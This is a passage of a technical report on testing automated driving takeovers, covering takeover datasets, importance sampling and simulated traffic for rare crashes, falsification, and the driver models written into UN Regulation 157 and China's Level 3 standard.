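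These 97 cases also show a weakness in the models. TTC, the GHR law and excess looming all require a reliable record of the vehicle ahead, and Wang and Zhou excluded episodes where that record was too patchy. If the car's sensors lose track of the vehicle ahead, excess looming would be zero or unavailable when the driver most needs help.

Video might fill some of this gap. For the March release, Wang and colleagues gave a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) three frames from before each of 285 critical takeovers. In 59% of cases, the model identified a useful visual cue, such as brake lights or a red traffic light, at least three seconds before the takeover. The test included only takeovers already known to be critical, so, like the Tongji test, it gives no false-alarm rate.

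### Who is missing from the recordings

The drivers in ADAS-TO chose to take part, and many installed the recorder themselves and offered their data after appeals in online forums and user groups. People who fit aftermarket driving software to their cars probably know its weaknesses better than someone who finds a similar feature in a hired car. Ten drivers supplied 40% of the clips in the March release. Testing a model on new drivers, as Wang and Zhou did, shows that it carries over from one enthusiast to another, but not that it carries over to the general public.

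Crashes are scarce too. Wang and Zhou give no count of them. In the Subaru study, Perez and colleagues recorded no crashes and nine near-crashes in 191,328 miles, and linked none of the nine to the automation. The cars covered only 28,048 of those miles with Level 2 engaged. Having no crashes in that distance is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one per 9,300 miles, so even this moderately large fleet provided very little evidence about safety.

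Even the reasons for taking over are mostly guesswork. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes the same problem in an earlier study of 739 takeovers by 16 drivers, which could group them by how the car moved but had no record of why each driver took over. ADAS-TO adds video of the road, which helps to distinguish a red light from a sudden cut-in but can't show whether the driver was frightened or impatient.

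The most serious gap in ADAS-TO is that it can't be used to estimate how many drivers fail to respond. It includes a clip only when the automation switched off, usually because the driver did something. Someone like the two BlueCruise drivers, who neither braked nor steered before impact, would appear only if the collision or the software ended the automated driving. A driver who failed to react to a hazard that then cleared by itself would not appear at all. The dataset can still be used to study how people brake once they respond.

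Finding those people requires continuous recordings, in which researchers can look for hazards that drivers left to the automation. BATON includes whole drives, but the automation was on and the car moving for only about 81 hours of them. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours would probably not appear in those hours.

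## Simulated drivers and the testing of rare events

Longer recordings would eventually capture rare failures, but a test fleet can't drive enough to measure how often they happen. Some researchers therefore simulate traffic in which dangerous events are far more common than on real roads. Most of this work tests cars that never need a human driver, so the simulated drivers are in the surrounding vehicles. The same mathematics applies to a simulated person who has to take back control.

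### Why road testing takes too long

Suppose that a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. If $p$ is small, we expect $np$ failures, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Getting this down to 10% takes 100 failures. If the failure happens once in a million trials, that means about 100 million trials. A more general formula appears in Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*:

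$$n\ \ge\ \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest acceptable relative error and $z$ sets the confidence level. The calculation above used $z=1$, or one standard error. For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96 and the number of trials rises to 384 million.

American drivers in 2013 had one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have a police-reported crash about every 38 years. Measuring the fatal crash rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 10 billion miles of driving, and a major software change could make the result out of date.

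### Building traffic from recorded drivers

Simulated miles are easy to produce, but the traffic has to contain realistic mistakes. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that a simulated automated car never crashed in five million runs in SUMO, an existing traffic simulator. The team's own simulator, built from recorded driving, produced 276 crashes in the same number of runs.

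Yan and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, had about 8,200 hours of recorded driving. Every tenth of a second, each of their simulated drivers takes one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². They set the probability of each action by counting how often real drivers took it at similar speeds and distances.

Small errors in these probabilities build up, because each action changes the situation for the next one. At first, the simulated speeds drifted well away from the recorded ones. To correct this, the researchers treated speed as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Let $\pi$ list the share of time that drivers spend at each speed, and let $\mathbf{P}$ hold the probabilities of moving from one speed to another. Traffic whose overall mix of speeds stays the same satisfies

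$$\pi^{T}\mathbf{P}=\pi^{T}$$

They set $\pi$ to the recorded shares and looked for the smallest change to the drivers' probabilities that satisfied this equation. The mismatch in speed fell from 0.79 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

A good match with everyday speeds is weak evidence about extreme behaviour. The simulated drivers cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², about half of what an emergency stop requires. They all share the same probabilities, so none is habitually reckless. The recordings cover only fast driving on dry roads in daylight, and the simulation uses standard driving equations for unrecorded situations. When smoothing the data, the researchers also left out states in which a crash was already inevitable. Those states, like the Berkeley controller's dropped trajectories, may include the behaviour that matters most.

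### Making danger frequent and correcting for it

Importance sampling is a way to simulate rare events often and still estimate their true probability. Let $x$ stand for everything the surrounding vehicles do in one run, and $P(x)$ for the probability of that run in realistic traffic. Let $\mathbb{1}_A(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is

$$P(A)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{1}_A(x)$$

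Now take a more dangerous kind of traffic, in which the same run has probability $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing:

$$P(A)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}_A(x)$$

This is the average result in the dangerous traffic if each crash counts as $w(x)=P(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. After $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat P(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}_A(x_i)$$

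Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases. The true risk is one in a million. The simulator makes the driver cut in on half of all trips, so each such trip has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 20,000 runs, we expect 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes:

$$\hat P(A)=\frac{100\times 0.0002}{20{,}000}=0.000001$$

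The estimate is correct, and with 100 crashes its relative error is about 10%. Ordinary simulation would have needed 100 million runs.

The dangerous traffic has to include every kind of crash that can happen in realistic traffic, and often enough. Suppose that sudden braking ahead also happens on one trip in 10,000, but the simulator produces it only once in a million runs. Each run with sudden braking then has a weight of 100. The 20,000 runs will probably include no such run, so the estimate will leave out that risk. If one did occur and end in a crash, it would add 0.005 to the estimate, which is 5,000 times the risk from cut-ins. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also give infinite variance.

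Long runs make this worse, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each time step:

$$w(x)=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the situation they are in. If the simulator alters their behaviour at hundreds of steps, the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few crashes then dominate the estimate. The Michigan researchers avoid this by altering one vehicle's behaviour at a few critical moments. Everywhere else, $q$ equals $P$ and the factor is 1.

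### The 2023 Michigan test environment

Zhao and colleagues' early version, based on 403,581 recorded lane changes, covered only a single vehicle cutting in. Each simulated mile was equivalent to 2,000 to 20,000 miles of ordinary driving. By 2023, the Michigan group could test a car in continuous traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how often the most threatening vehicle nearby should make a hostile manoeuvre. They penalised the network for crashes with large weights in the estimate, because these make the estimate unstable.

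"Dense" means the network learned only from critical moments. In a simpler task, where the network just had to cause crashes, leaving out the other moments removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data. An otherwise identical network trained on all the data failed to learn the task.

The researchers counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
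|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, reacted to virtual vehicles. The comparison figure of 25 million ordinary tests was calculated, since nobody drove them.

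For the 400 m motorway, Feng and colleagues checked their method against 234 million ordinary simulations, and the crash rates agreed. About one in 6.3 million ordinary simulations ended in a crash, or only about 37 crashes in total. That is enough for a rough check of the overall rate but not of each type of crash. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100 times because the crashes had unequal weights.

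Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of their ordinary simulation. Whether they also match results on a real road depends on how well the simulated drivers represent real ones.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are also hard to learn from, because driving involves so many variables and almost none of the data concern danger. A neural network learns by averaging, over many examples, how each one suggests changing its settings. Suppose that only a share $\rho$ of the examples are critical, and that the suggestions from the others are just as large but cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then contribute only noise. Liu and Feng prove that

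$$\frac{\text{variance using all examples}}{\text{variance using critical examples only}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}$$

If one example in a million is critical, using all the examples instead of only the critical ones makes the variance at least a million times larger. Safer cars make the problem worse because they generate fewer critical examples. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, but the ratio in driving data often exceeds a million to one.

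They propose three remedies: collecting and using more data on rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations from arising. The 2023 study is an example of the first, and it worked because a simulator can produce as many critical moments as the researchers want. Driver models lack this advantage, since discarding ordinary driving does not reveal how often real people fall asleep or look at a phone. Someone also has to decide which moments are critical, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may look normal until a hazard appears.

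### Adding human error to the simulated traffic

The group has since released its simulator as open-source software. Liu (2025) describes it in *TeraSim* as a tool for finding unknown failures and estimating crash rates. The group has also changed how its simulated drivers make mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that traffic built from recorded driving may have the wrong crash rate, because the recordings contain so few dangerous events.

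Their new simulated drivers sometimes ignore one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a driver running a red light or a collision at a roundabout. To set the probabilities of these errors, the researchers compare the simulated crashes with real crash records. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to crashes of type $k$, and $I_i$ is the factor by which they scale that error up or down, the simulated frequency of that crash type is

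$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i$$

A program chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring these frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. The equation holds only for small changes, so the researchers then rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the driving software Autoware among simulated human drivers, who crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Estimating its crash rate took about 3,500 simulated laps. The tests also showed that Autoware could get stuck at a roundabout when another vehicle edged in, and its developers fixed the fault. Autoware received the true positions of all other vehicles, so its crash rate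 does not include failures to detect them.

The close match with Michigan's crash rate is not strong evidence that the simulated mistakes are realistic, because the researchers had adjusted them to fit crash records. Different mistakes can also produce the same rate. Suppose drivers have either 100 short lapses per million miles, 3% of which end in a crash, or ten long lapses, 30% of which do. Both give three crashes per million miles, but an automated car that can avoid other drivers only during short lapses would be much safer in traffic where lapses are short.

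### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

Falsification is a search for behaviour that makes a system break a stated rule. A program scores each simulated drive against the rule, giving a negative score if the drive breaks it, and keeps changing the inputs to lower the score. For example, if a car near a red light must stay below 10 m/s, a car approaching at 12 m/s scores −2.

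Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, used this method to find the limits of what a human driver might do. They worked out which rules drivers had kept in 556 recorded drives through one junction in Ann Arbor. For instance, no one drove faster than 25.5 m/s, though the posted limit was 15.6 m/s. A falsification program then generated about 32,000 drives that broke these rules. The researchers trained neural networks to distinguish the real drives from examples of the generated ones, which they labelled "non-human". A controller following another car could use such a network to rule out braking that no human would do.

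The networks were more than 99% accurate, but Sohani and colleagues suspect the task was too easy. The generated drivers could switch from hard braking to full acceleration within half a second, which real drivers do not do. In many cases, the resulting braking limit was no tighter than the car's physical limit.

A bigger problem for safety is that the training data label some drives that break traffic norms as non-human, although Sohani and colleagues accept that people sometimes break these norms. In one generated drive, the car keeps its speed towards a red light, as it might if the driver were looking at a phone. A controller that relied on this label could rule out a rare mistake that real people make.

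Falsification also does not measure how likely a failure is. Suppose one car fails only when two other drivers make a precise sequence of moves that happens once in a billion miles, and another fails whenever the driver ahead looks down for three seconds. A search might find one failure in each car, although the second car is far more dangerous. A search that finds nothing does not prove that a car is safe, because it can miss failures.

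The two methods work well together because a search can find a type of failure, and importance sampling can then make it more frequent and weight it correctly. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) look, with similar aims, for a set of test cases from recorded driving that represents ordinary traffic and also covers high-risk situations.

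### A simulated driver takes over

Testing a handover in simulation requires a model of the driver. Markkula and colleagues used their linked accumulators to simulate a car that hands control to its driver at 120 km/h with a stationary vehicle ahead. They varied the time left, how hard the car braked by itself, and whether the driver already knew that the next lane was free.

With a TTC of two seconds and the car braking at 6 m/s², knowing that the next lane was free cut the crash risk from about 80% to about 20%. The obstacle is 67 m away and the car needs 93 m to stop at that rate, so the driver has to steer to avoid it. In the model, a driver who is unsure about the next lane spends time checking it before steering. For drivers who knew the lane was free, the risk was nearly as low when the car did not brake at all.

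This suggests that a car could make handovers safer by telling the driver which lane is free, but the percentages are not reliable. Markkula and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their simulated drivers usually crashed if they only braked, whereas apparently nobody crashed in the experiment being simulated, so the braking part of the model may be wrong. The simulation also did not model the takeover itself. It assumed that drivers start with four seconds left after a request seven seconds before the obstacle, and with 3.5 seconds left after a five-second request, so it left out the variation in takeover times, including the few very slow drivers.

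### When the driver model is wrong by a factor of ten

Importance sampling could include those slow drivers. Suppose that a model assumes one driver in 10,000 is asleep when the car requests a takeover, that 90% of sleeping drivers crash, and that other drivers crash once in 100,000 takeovers (all invented). The predicted risk is

$$0.0001\times 0.9+0.9999\times 0.00001\approx 0.0001$$

A simulator could reach this answer quickly by making half of the drivers sleep and giving each of those runs a weight of 0.0002. But if one driver in 1,000 is really asleep, the true risk is about 0.0009, and the estimated risk from sleeping drivers is ten times too low. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error, because the wrong probability is part of every weight. If the model contains no sleeping drivers, the estimated risk from them is zero.

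Researchers can at least find out how much such an error would matter without running new simulations. They can keep the same runs, replace $P(x)$ with another driver model's probabilities and recalculate the weights. A designer who does not know whether one driver in 10,000 or one in 1,000 is asleep can then report the risk for both.

### Checking the rare responses

A tenfold error can easily hide in a model that fits ordinary behaviour well. For the urgency of cut-ins, measured as 1/TTC, Zhao and colleagues found that either an exponential or a Pareto distribution was a reasonable fit, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. Take an invented example in which both distributions have a mean of 0.1 per second and the Pareto has a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1):

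| Distribution | Cut-ins with TTC below 5 s | Cut-ins with TTC below 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| Pareto | 13.4% | 0.057% |

The two distributions give almost the same frequency of moderately urgent cut-ins, but differ about twelvefold for the most dangerous ones. In 100,000 cut-ins, we would expect about five below one second with the first distribution and 57 with the second, so it would be easy to tell which was right. In 1,000 cut-ins, there would probably be none with either. Gold's 753 takeovers would be too few to settle a similar question about drivers.

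One easy way to test a simulated driver is to see whether it can reproduce failures that have already happened. A model in which everyone who faces the road responds in time could not reproduce what happened with the Swedish drivers who looked at an obstacle and hit it. A model that passes this test could still give the wrong probabilities for such failures.

Checking the probabilities takes many observations. The Michigan group could compare its simulated traffic with five years of crash records, but Level 3 cars are probably still too uncommon to provide a similar record of handovers. Near-misses are more frequent than crashes, so researchers could use them to test a model sooner, if the same kinds of mistake cause both. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one driver in 10,000 is asleep when asked to take over, researchers would need about 30,000 takeover requests with no sleeping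 drivers. The recordings would have to include every request, whether or not the driver responded, which rules out a dataset like ADAS-TO.

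## Driver models written into vehicle rules

Regulators have to approve Level 3 cars before anyone has recorded enough handovers to test a driver model thoroughly, so they write simple driver models into the rules. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes models of both the real person in the driver's seat, who may have to take over, and an imaginary person driving in place of the automation. Regulators use the imaginary driver to decide which crashes the automation has to avoid.

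The current version of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

### Checking that the driver is available

The automation can start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available. If the driver then unbuckles, or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request.

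The driver counts as available only if they have passed at least two separate checks in the last 30 seconds. Blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and using a control that only the driver can reach are all acceptable checks. If the driver fails this test, the car gives a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after passing both checks. In the slowest sequence these limits allow, the car detects the problem after 30 seconds, warns the driver for 15 and then waits another 10 for a response to its takeover request. It starts to stop after 55 seconds, having travelled 2 km at 130 km/h. The automation keeps driving throughout, which makes the delay less dangerous, and a manufacturer can use faster checks.

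The availability test is easy to pass, since someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat. The regulation has a stricter test for the moment of takeover. If the driver responds to a request just by gripping the wheel, the automation switches off only once the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The weakness of this test is that people can look at a hazard without realising that they need to act, as the Swedish test-track experiments showed.

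### Ten seconds before the car stops by itself

The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough that it can stop before reaching the event if the driver never responds.

The car keeps driving after the request, although it may slow down. Within four seconds it must make the warning stronger and add a vibration or other signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not take over, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and stops, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Cars approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre to reach a safer place.

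These figures set a minimum distance for planned requests. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), ten seconds of driving and a stop at 4 m/s² take

$$36.1\times 10+\frac{36.1^2}{2\times 4}\approx 361+163=524\ \text{m}$$

so the driver gets a time budget of at least 14.5 seconds, if the car holds its speed while it waits.

The ten-second rule sets how long the car must wait before treating the driver as unresponsive. It allows for drivers who take longer, like the 0.8% in the earlier log-normal illustration. Their cars would start slowing to a stop, and they could still take over while this happened. The rule works only if the automation can drive safely for the full ten seconds and then find somewhere reasonable to stop.

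The rule also does not cover how well the person drives after taking over, so a driver who takes the wheel after nine seconds and then steers badly has still met the requirement.

### When there is less time

A driver may get far less than ten seconds' notice of a sudden hazard. If a lorry sheds its load 70 m ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the car would reach the load in 2.5 seconds, less than the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. To stop in time, the car would have to brake at 5.5 m/s².

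The regulation defines an emergency as a collision risk that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid. The automation must then respond on its own, by braking as hard as necessary or by swerving if that is at least as safe. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or block driver input that would cause a collision, much as the Berkeley controller corrected a driver's steering. This emergency rule does not depend on any prediction about the driver.

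The regulation relies on the driver much more when the car breaks down. After a severe failure, such as a loss of braking, the car may start its minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately, so the driver may have the least time to take over when the car most needs help. The automation may also no longer meet the safety requirements, and the regulation requires only that it aim for a safe handover.

All of these duties begin when the car detects a problem, so none of them helps in a silent failure.

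### A model driver as the yardstick

No automation can avoid every crash, so the regulation has to define which crashes are acceptable. In general, it requires the automation to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex turns this phrase into two model drivers that can be simulated in three kinds of conflict: a car cutting in, a car ahead swerving out of the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. Both models can brake but not steer, and a crash counts as preventable if the model driver avoids it.

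| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react to a cut-in when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two paths seem likely to cross and the gap is too short |
| Perception time | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking level | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s | In proportion to the danger, up to 6 m/s² |

Model 1 also brakes only if the TTC is below two seconds.

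These models describe someone who is driving, not someone who is supervising the automation or resting. Each model also represents a single driver who always reacts after the same delay.

### One cut-in worked through

Suppose that the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car in the next lane is doing 20 m/s and moves across at 1 m/s. Its centre passes the 0.375 m mark when it is 25 m ahead. Model 1 responds as follows:

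| Time | Model 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts to perceive the cut-in | 25.0 m |
| 0.4 s | Recognises the danger | 21.0 m |
| 1.15 s | Starts braking | 13.5 m |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking | 8.0 m |
| 2.77 s | Matches the other car's speed | 4.0 m |

The model driver avoids the crash with 4 m to spare, so the automation would have to avoid it too. If the initial gap had been 20 m, the model driver would have hit the other car, and the crash would count as unpreventable.

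For ordinary cut-ins, however, the regulation also has a binding formula. The automation must avoid a car that cuts in at a steady speed, and whose sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, if

$$\text{TTC}>\frac{\text{closing speed}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

The first term is the TTC needed to match the other car's speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second adds 0.35 seconds for delay. The TTC is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane line. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m.

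If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m wide, the tyre gets there 0.78 seconds after the start of the table. A starting gap of 20 m has by then shrunk to 12.3 m. The automation must therefore avoid this crash, even though model 1 could not. According to the annex, automation may prevent some crashes that a human driver could not. The model drivers matter mainly where the formula does not apply, for example when the other car brakes as it cuts in.

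Model 2 responds to the other car's first sideways movement, and starts braking at 4 m/s² about 0.8 seconds before model 1 does. It also brakes much more readily at long range. If the other car were 90 m ahead, with a time to collision of nine seconds, model 2 would still brake at about 2 m/s² as soon as that car started to drift towards its lane.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turns the binding formula into a simulated driver and compares it with both of the annex's models. The regulation therefore contains three different standards for the same cut-in.

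### The model drivers in real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked both model drivers against real people. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked to avoid a crash. The researchers reconstructed the two cars' movements from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model driver respond instead.

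| Compared with the real driver | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked (no crash) | 4 | 0 |

Model 1 typically braked half a second later than the real driver. The other car was usually 0.24 m over the lane line when the model braked, but 0.23 m short of it when the real driver did. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and model 1 failed to prevent three of those.

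All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds to respond, however urgent the situation is, whereas people respond faster to more urgent events, as the evidence-accumulation models predict. In the example above, the other car moves across at 1 m/s and is 0.7 m into the lane when model 1 starts braking. At 1.5 m/s, it would be 1.25 m into the lane.

Model 2 typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver, and in five events it braked more than two seconds earlier. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary German motorway traffic, which Olleja and colleagues cite, it often braked for cars that never left their lane.

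Model 1 has a serious fault as a safety standard, because automation that only matched it could crash in situations where ordinary drivers would not. Model 2 may be too strict, because it can avoid a crash by having slowed down earlier for a harmless drift that any human would ignore. A standard that strict might delay automation that is already safer than people, or encourage manufacturers to build cars that brake for no obvious reason.

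The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the study used only near-crashes, so the human drivers avoided a crash every time. This bias is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the initial search were crashes. A larger concern is that 38 cut-ins are too few to estimate how often model 1 would crash. The study also left out distracted drivers, which is appropriate for a benchmark meant to represent a careful driver.

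### What has happened since

Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), repeats the criticism and adds that nobody has made clear what it means for the models to serve as "guidance", the regulation's term. Manufacturers might aim only to match them. Olleja suggests that better models would account for how urgent and how surprising a situation is. The models remain in use. The testing method in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, published in May 2026, uses model 2 with its original values.

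The first four supplements to the current version deal with other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). In September 2026 a UN working party backed further amendments on approvals across several countries and on safety management. A vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

A broader UN regulation on automated driving is also close to adoption. It requires automation to match or exceed a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and then issued a notice. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of that notice. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group have proposed that a car should go straight to its fallback when there is too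 little time for a handover, according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs. Their proposal would write into law the choice between stopping and asking the driver to take over, which the decision-analysis controller failed to make.

### China's standard and the monitoring duties

China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the new standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

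The Chinese standard has the same two requirements as the UN regulation. Automation must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and a Level 3 car must monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to the Chinese newspaper report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). Independent laboratories will test cars on tracks, on public roads and in simulation.

Both parts depend on how regulators put the words into practice. The UN's two model drivers represent the same "competent and careful" person, yet they brake at quite different moments. Similarly, "ability to take over" could mean that the driver is awake and in the seat, which is close to the UN's availability test, or that the driver would respond well within a given time, which is much harder to establish.

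Other rules require only driver monitoring. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to warn distracted drivers, and Japan will require driver monitoring from September 2031. A distraction warning makes most sense in manual driving or at Level 2, where UN Regulation 171 requires the driver to stay engaged.

Detecting distraction requires a car to estimate where the driver is looking now, whereas predicting a takeover requires it to estimate what the driver would do after a request that it has not yet made. A Level 3 driver who is answering emails is distracted but may take over well with ten seconds' notice. A drunk driver may not count as distracted while facing the road, even though alcohol can impair the takeover.

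Distraction detectors and takeover predictions also need different tests. An engineer can check a distraction detector against video of the driver's eyes. Checking a takeover prediction requires an actual takeover, and the car usually makes these predictions without then requesting one. The same camera can supply data for both, but passing a distraction test does not show that a car can predict a takeover.

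### A fixed number or a personal prediction

The best argument for a fixed number is that outsiders can check it. A test engineer can measure the ten-second wait with a stopwatch, and the wait is the same for every manufacturer and after every software update. Regulation 157 also requires a data recorder that tracks interactions between the driver and the automation, so an investigator can check after a crash whether the car waited. A learned prediction would need new evidence for each version. As the earlier calculation showed, demonstrating a failure rate below 0.5% for one group of drivers takes about 600 takeovers without a failure.

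Model 1 was published with faults, but Olleja and colleagues could find them because the regulation lists every value and anyone can download software that runs the model. If each manufacturer used its own confidential driver model, the same faults could go unnoticed until people crashed.

The argument for predicting each driver's takeover time is that ten seconds is far longer than an alert driver needs and may be too short for someone with a laptop and a child on the back seat. A fixed wait can also be pointless. Unless the car has a severe failure, Regulation 157 requires it to wait ten seconds before starting its minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if its camera shows that the driver has collapsed. The car can slow down during the wait.

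These approaches are compatible if the prediction is used only to give drivers more time. Suppose 80 of 10,000 drivers need more than ten seconds, and a program identifies 70% of them, about the share of slow takeovers that Kim and Jo's best model identified. If the car gives those 56 drivers an earlier request, the other 24 still get ten seconds. But if the car also shortens the wait to six seconds for everyone the program labels fast, it makes things worse for those 24 and for every driver labelled fast who needs between six and ten seconds.

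Regulation 157 already permits most of this. Ten seconds is the minimum wait, so a manufacturer may wait longer, request a takeover earlier when it can foresee the problem, or treat a driver as unavailable at any time. A regulator could approve such additions with less evidence than it would need for a shorter wait, because a wrong prediction would usually interrupt the driver unnecessarily without shortening the ten seconds.
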